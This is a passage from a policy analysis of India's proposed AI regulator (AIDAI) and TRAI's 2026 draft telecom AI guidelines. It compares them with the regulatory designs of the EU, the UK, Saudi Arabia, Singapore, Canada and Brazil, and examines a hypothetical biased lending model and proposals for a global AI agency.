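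On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said the risks of AI now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that the government had said only months earlier that a cross-sector law was unnecessary. The change brought the government closer to TRAI's 2023 position, but a general AI law need not create a general AI regulator. Parliament could instead give new duties to sector regulators, or extend the Data Protection Board's powers beyond personal data.

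Vaishnaw's remarks fit a limited regulator better than a powerful one. He thought legislation alone could not govern AI and industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with its risks. A techno-legal law could still answer TRAI's objection to self-regulation if it empowered someone to check that companies' safeguards worked. Who enforced the law would therefore matter as much as its technical standards.

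The paper had not appeared by 6 December 2026, about a month after the deadline. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which linked it to global concerns over AI and encryption. Some delay is understandable when the technology changes this quickly, but a ministry that waits for AI to settle down before consulting may wait a long time. A standing regulator could update its rules more easily than Parliament could amend a law.

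### TRAI's draft guidelines for telecoms

While MeitY prepared its paper, TRAI turned back to telecom, which it already regulates. In a speech to telecom operators on 14 September 2026, Lahoti asked them to assess risks, test models before use and keep logs of automated decisions. He also wanted people to be able to override an AI system quickly, and services to continue if the system failed, as The Pioneer reported in *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). One of his concerns was that a fraud-detection system might identify a legitimate customer as harmful.

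On 30 October TRAI published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services, and invited comments until 27 November. Its stated aim was to apply the *India AI Governance Guidelines* consistently in telecoms, so TRAI was now acting as a sector regulator within the government's framework. The draft contains several duties for operators:

- Operators would adopt an AI policy approved by their boards and classify their AI systems by risk, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.
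- They would set up internal committees on AI safety, as Kumar (2026) reported in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*.
- They would need approval before using AI systems, and would report incidents of critical or high severity, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026).
- They would answer directly for failures in the AI they use, including AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026).

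These duties answer some of the questions TRAI left open in 2023. Operators would classify their own systems, so TRAI would need to check a sample of the classifications for understated risks. Incident reports would help, because a serious failure in a system that its operator had called low-risk would show that the label was wrong. TRAI had not included incident reporting among the authority's 25 functions. The draft sets no deadline for these reports, though speed matters a great deal when a network fails.

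The draft is also clearer about who is responsible for a system. An operator could not blame a vendor for a faulty fraud detector. This seems fair for companies as large as Jio and Airtel, which can demand test results and compensation in their contracts. It would not suit every sector, because a small clinic that buys a diagnostic tool has much less power over the vendor.

The duties may not be legally binding. *Free Press Journal* called human oversight and incident reporting mandatory, but TRAI called the document "guidelines", which do not normally carry penalties by themselves. TRAI could make the duties binding by issuing them as directions under section 13 of its Act, but only for telecom companies. If a vendor sold the same customer-service chatbot to Airtel and a hospital chain, TRAI could require Airtel, but not the hospitals, to report a serious failure to it.

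## How the design compares with AI regulators in other jurisdictions

Before proposing the authority, TRAI reviewed the approaches to AI taken by the European Union, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia, Australia, the OECD, Singapore and the United States (paragraphs 2.28 to 2.51 of its recommendations). None of the seven included an independent regulator covering AI in every sector, so TRAI had no working example of what it was proposing.

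### What TRAI borrowed

TRAI rarely credited an idea to a particular country, but parts of its proposal have close parallels in the review:

- The risk categories resemble those in the EU's draft AI Act of April 2021. The draft treated systems that judge creditworthiness or help to recruit staff as high-risk, and asked little of chatbots beyond telling users that they were dealing with a machine.
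- The stages at which the principles would apply, from design to refinement, closely match a list in Australia's voluntary ethics framework of 2019.
- The "model AI Governance Framework" that the authority would write has almost the same name as a voluntary guide that Singapore's data protection commission first published in 2019.
- The combination of AI and data resembles the Saudi Data & AI Authority (SDAIA), which dates from 2019. TRAI's earlier plan for a data council supplied many of the data functions, so the Saudi example may have influenced little more than the name.
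- The MSB resembles a council that has advised Singapore's government on the ethical use of AI and data since 2018, although TRAI credited the idea to Indian respondents.

TRAI left out the EU draft's strictest category, which covered systems too dangerous to allow. According to TRAI, the draft would have banned social scoring and police use of live facial recognition in public places. TRAI put law enforcement in its high-risk category and proposed no bans, so Indian police could use live facial recognition if they met the authority's requirements. This is surprising because TRAI had warned that, without comprehensive regulation, surveillance tools would weaken free speech and privacy.

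TRAI also described the EU's categories but not who would enforce them. The EU draft relied on national authorities and left banks to their financial supervisors. TRAI therefore proposed that a single regulator apply categories taken from a system with many regulators.

### Why TRAI did not follow the United Kingdom

The UK government had chosen five general principles, including fairness and a right to contest decisions, and left existing regulators to apply them. The principles had no statutory force, and regulators would begin with guidance and voluntary measures. TRAI summarised this accurately but never directly explained why it rejected the approach. Judging by its later arguments, TRAI probably rejected it because it believed that many AI risks fell outside every existing regulator's jurisdiction and because it distrusted voluntary rules.

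Distrust of voluntary rules is a weak reason for rejecting the British model. In paragraph 2.70, TRAI used the UK's "light-touch approach" to illustrate the contrast between government-led regulation and self-regulation by industry. But British regulators already had binding powers over lending, competition and personal data. Although the AI principles were voluntary, a bank still had to follow lending law when a computer made the decision.

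### The AIDAI and six foreign designs

The EU, the UK, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have bodies that already operate. The AIDAI and its Canadian and Brazilian counterparts have been designed but not set up.

| Design and status | New or existing body | Independence from ministers | Binding powers | Duties before deployment | Responsibility for data policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDAI: proposed in 2023 | New name, with TRAI doing the work | Partial; TRAI must follow policy directions | Could write regulations, but has no listed power to inspect or fine | Mandatory for high-risk uses, with details left open | Broad, including the sharing and sale of data |
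| European Union: operating, with some rules delayed | New AI Office, alongside national authorities | AI Office belongs to the European Commission; national authorities must act independently | Yes, including fines | Detailed duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Mostly with other bodies |
| United Kingdom: operating | Existing regulators | Varies by regulator | Under each regulator's own laws | Only those in existing laws | With a separate data protection regulator and ministers |
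| Saudi Arabia: operating | SDAIA, new in 2019 | None; it answers to the prime minister | Over personal data; its AI ethics principles are voluntary | Voluntary principles | Broad, including government data |
| Singapore: operating | Existing data protection commission | Limited; it is part of a government agency | Over personal data; its AI framework is voluntary | Voluntary testing | Personal data |
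| Canada: bill lapsed in January 2025 | New commissioner inside a ministry | None; the minister would choose an official | Yes, held by the minister | Assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems | Narrow, covering anonymised data used in AI |
| Brazil: bills before Congress | Existing data protection agency, alongside sector regulators | Partial; a council made up mostly of ministers would approve guidelines | Yes, including audits and sanctions | Impact assessments for high-risk systems | Personal data |

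Saudi Arabia's SDAIA is the closest to the AIDAI in the range of its work, but it is an arm of the government. Its objectives include getting public bodies to use more AI and promoting the kingdom's image as a leader in the field. It also hosts government data through its National Information Center. The prime minister's backing presumably helps it obtain data from reluctant ministries. Similar coordination seems considerably harder for the independent regulator TRAI wanted, which would work in a federal country where state governments control many of the records.

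The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill the Canadian government introduced in June 2022, would have created an AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have been an official in the ministry responsible for promoting industry, with less protection from dismissal than TRAI's members have. The bill's enforcement powers were much stronger than those in TRAI's proposal. The minister could have ordered an audit or told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking the main duties could have reached 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

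Brazil and Singapore also combine work on data and AI in one body, but in each country that body's purpose is to protect personal data. Neither body has the competing job, proposed for the AIDAI, of persuading organisations to share and sell data.

### The European Union's delay

The final AI Act became law in 2024. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and national authorities supervise most other systems. The draft that TRAI reviewed had no rules for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers added them after such models became popular, whereas TRAI decided that foundation models needed no separate rules for now.

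An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported, and changed the timetable:

- Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent, were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.
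- Rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in lending and recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was August 2026.
- Rules for high-risk AI inside products will apply from 2 August 2028.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. India would face the same problem. An authority could adopt TRAI's five principles quickly, but a developer cannot test a product for "fairness" until someone specifies what to measure and what result is acceptable. TRAI's plan for standards and testing laboratories is therefore more important than its place among the recommendatory functions suggests.

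TRAI's wish to do the AIDAI's work itself is less unusual when compared with European practice. Slovenia's telecom regulator, AKOS, publishes guidance on the EU's AI Act, and Germany's government proposed giving its telecom and energy regulator the central role in enforcing the Act. But both countries are applying a law that defines the regulator's duties and leaves banking to financial supervisors, whereas TRAI would have had to write many of the rules itself.

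### Brazil's combination of central and sector regulators

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill on 10 December 2024. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* reported that the vote was symbolic, with no individual count, and that three senators declared their opposition. The lower house planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but missed the date because of political deadlock and the approaching elections, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the lower house with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

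The government sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025, which sets out who would regulate AI. Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, submitted its text to the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers for review. The bill divides the work as follows:

- A council of up to five ministers and the head of the data protection agency (ANPD) would set national policy and approve guidelines for regulators.
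- ANPD would write binding general rules, for example on impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents.
- Sector regulators would write specific rules for their own fields, carry out audits and impose sanctions.
- ANPD would have full regulatory powers over any activity without a sector regulator.

Brazil's ANPD would supervise AI uses that no other regulator covers, which is the gap that most concerned TRAI. For example, it would supervise software for screening job applicants if no other regulator did, while the central bank would keep its authority over lending. The AIDAI would instead have written rules for every sector, including those with capable regulators.

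The Brazilian bill is also clearer about how to decide whether a use is high-risk. Regulators would consider how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be repaired, and how it affects vulnerable groups and children. They could reclassify a system after notifying the company. An advisory committee would include people affected by AI, who would have no reserved seat on TRAI's proposed MSB.

The division of power could still cause disputes. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) raised the question of whether a regulator meant to fill gaps should also set parameters that specialist regulators must follow. The bill lets ANPD agree with other regulators on who does what, which would help if they did so before a dispute arose. The council would also give ministers considerable influence over how regulators treat the government's own AI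 systems.

### A loan application in three jurisdictions

Suppose a bank buys a system that decides loan applications. The developer trained it on past loans, and it rejects applicants from a minority group more often than other applicants with the same finances.

Under TRAI's proposal, the system would count as high-risk and all five principles would apply. The AIDAI would write the rules, while RBI would presumably continue to supervise the bank. Before deployment, the bank or the developer would have to meet requirements that TRAI left the AIDAI to define. The AIDAI could not fine the bank for breaking them, and RBI could punish the bank only if the same conduct broke a rule that RBI enforces.

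In the EU, the bank's financial supervisor would normally enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. Before selling the system, the developer would have to examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and provide for human oversight. The developer would certify compliance itself, without an outside laboratory. Orrick noted that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should help the developer. Many lenders would also have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. For a large company, a breach of the main duties could bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

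EU data protection law already gives loan applicants some protection by restricting decisions made entirely by computer. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority would supervise the lender, and the data protection regulator would supervise its use of personal data. The lender needs authorisation to offer consumer credit and must reasonably assess whether each borrower can repay. It would also normally have to assess the risks to applicants' data before using the system, but it would not need either regulator to approve the model. The Financial Conduct Authority can impose unlimited fines or restrict the lender's business, and the data protection regulator can fine the lender up to 17.5 million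 pounds or 4% of turnover. Applicants can also complain to an ombudsman for free.

The UK has no general AI law, but it already has stronger sanctions for biased lending models than TRAI proposed. However, its financial rules fall mainly on the lender, who may not be able to inspect the model. The EU also places detailed duties on the developer, which is more likely to prevent the bias before anyone is refused a loan because of it. India could adopt similar duties and let the RBI enforce them, without giving a new authority control over lending.

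### One regulator or many

Sector regulators know their fields and can often act under existing laws. While Brazil's Congress delayed its vote, the country's medical council issued rules that took effect in August 2026. The rules leave the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to a doctor and prohibit AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients, according to TozziniFreire. Brazil's telecom regulator adopted eight binding principles for AI in 2025. A central authority would have needed to consult both bodies to write rules this specific, and would probably have taken longer.

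A medical council mainly governs doctors and clinics, so its rules may not protect a patient who asks a general chatbot for a diagnosis at home. A central regulator could set rules for the chatbot's developer.

ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024) used a similar argument for the agency's own leading role. It reasoned that the right to data protection extends across public and private life, which suits the agency to a technology used in many fields. A presentation published by Brazil's lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, argues instead that most AI applications involve no personal data, and suggests that ministries regulate the sectors that have no regulator. ANPD's experience would be more useful for a credit model than for one that controls a power station. But ministries would be poor regulators of systems they use themselves.

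An Indian case illustrates that last problem. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because the state of Telangana's computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system removed thousands of families from the programme, and they had to prove they were poor enough to qualify. No law required an official to check the system's decision.

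This case is better evidence for a central regulator than any of the harms TRAI lists. RBI and the medical authorities had no reason to intervene, and families had to appeal to the same government that used the system. Pattanaik wanted India to borrow the EU's risk-based approach and hold the state to the same standard as business. A central authority could enforce such a law only if it could investigate state governments without ministers being able to order it to stop.

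Another argument for a central body is that few agencies can afford to hire many AI specialists. The UK government set aside 10 million pounds in 2024 to help its regulators build AI expertise. A central team could do the technical testing for all the regulators without taking over their decisions.

These cases support having a central body set minimum standards and oversee AI uses that no sector regulator covers, while sector regulators keep enforcing the rules in their own fields. Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023 but has kept to this division, with its government's draft law assigning credit scoring to the Bank of Spain. TRAI was right that some AI uses need a new regulator, but the foreign cases give little support for making that regulator the main rule-maker in banking or medicine.

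### TRAI's call for a global agency

In paragraphs 2.94 to 2.99, TRAI argued that national rules would not be enough, because AI products cross borders and countries have different priorities. It wanted India to work with other governments to form a global agency that would be the main international body for the "development, standardization and responsible use of AI". TRAI cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in June 2023 compared such an agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

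The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. TRAI did not propose inspections for AI, so its agency would have been closer to a standards organisation. Inspecting AI would also be harder in some respects than measuring a stock of uranium, because a developer can copy a trained model to another country in hours. An AI inspectorate would probably have to start with large data centres, which are easier to find.

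No international body has powers over AI comparable to the IAEA's. Several do parts of the work that TRAI described:

- UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but it is not binding.
- The Global Partnership on AI, of which India is a founding member, supports research and shares good practice. It joined forces with the OECD in 2024.
- The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in 2025. Neither can inspect a company or order it to change a product.
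- The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It relies on the countries that join to enforce its terms.

A global agency with real powers would need the United States and China to take part, because they have the leading AI companies. Their presidents set AI regulation aside when they met in late September 2026, according to Senado Notícias. Without a global agency, India can still help write technical standards and share incident information with other regulators. TRAI included international cooperation among the AIDAI's functions.
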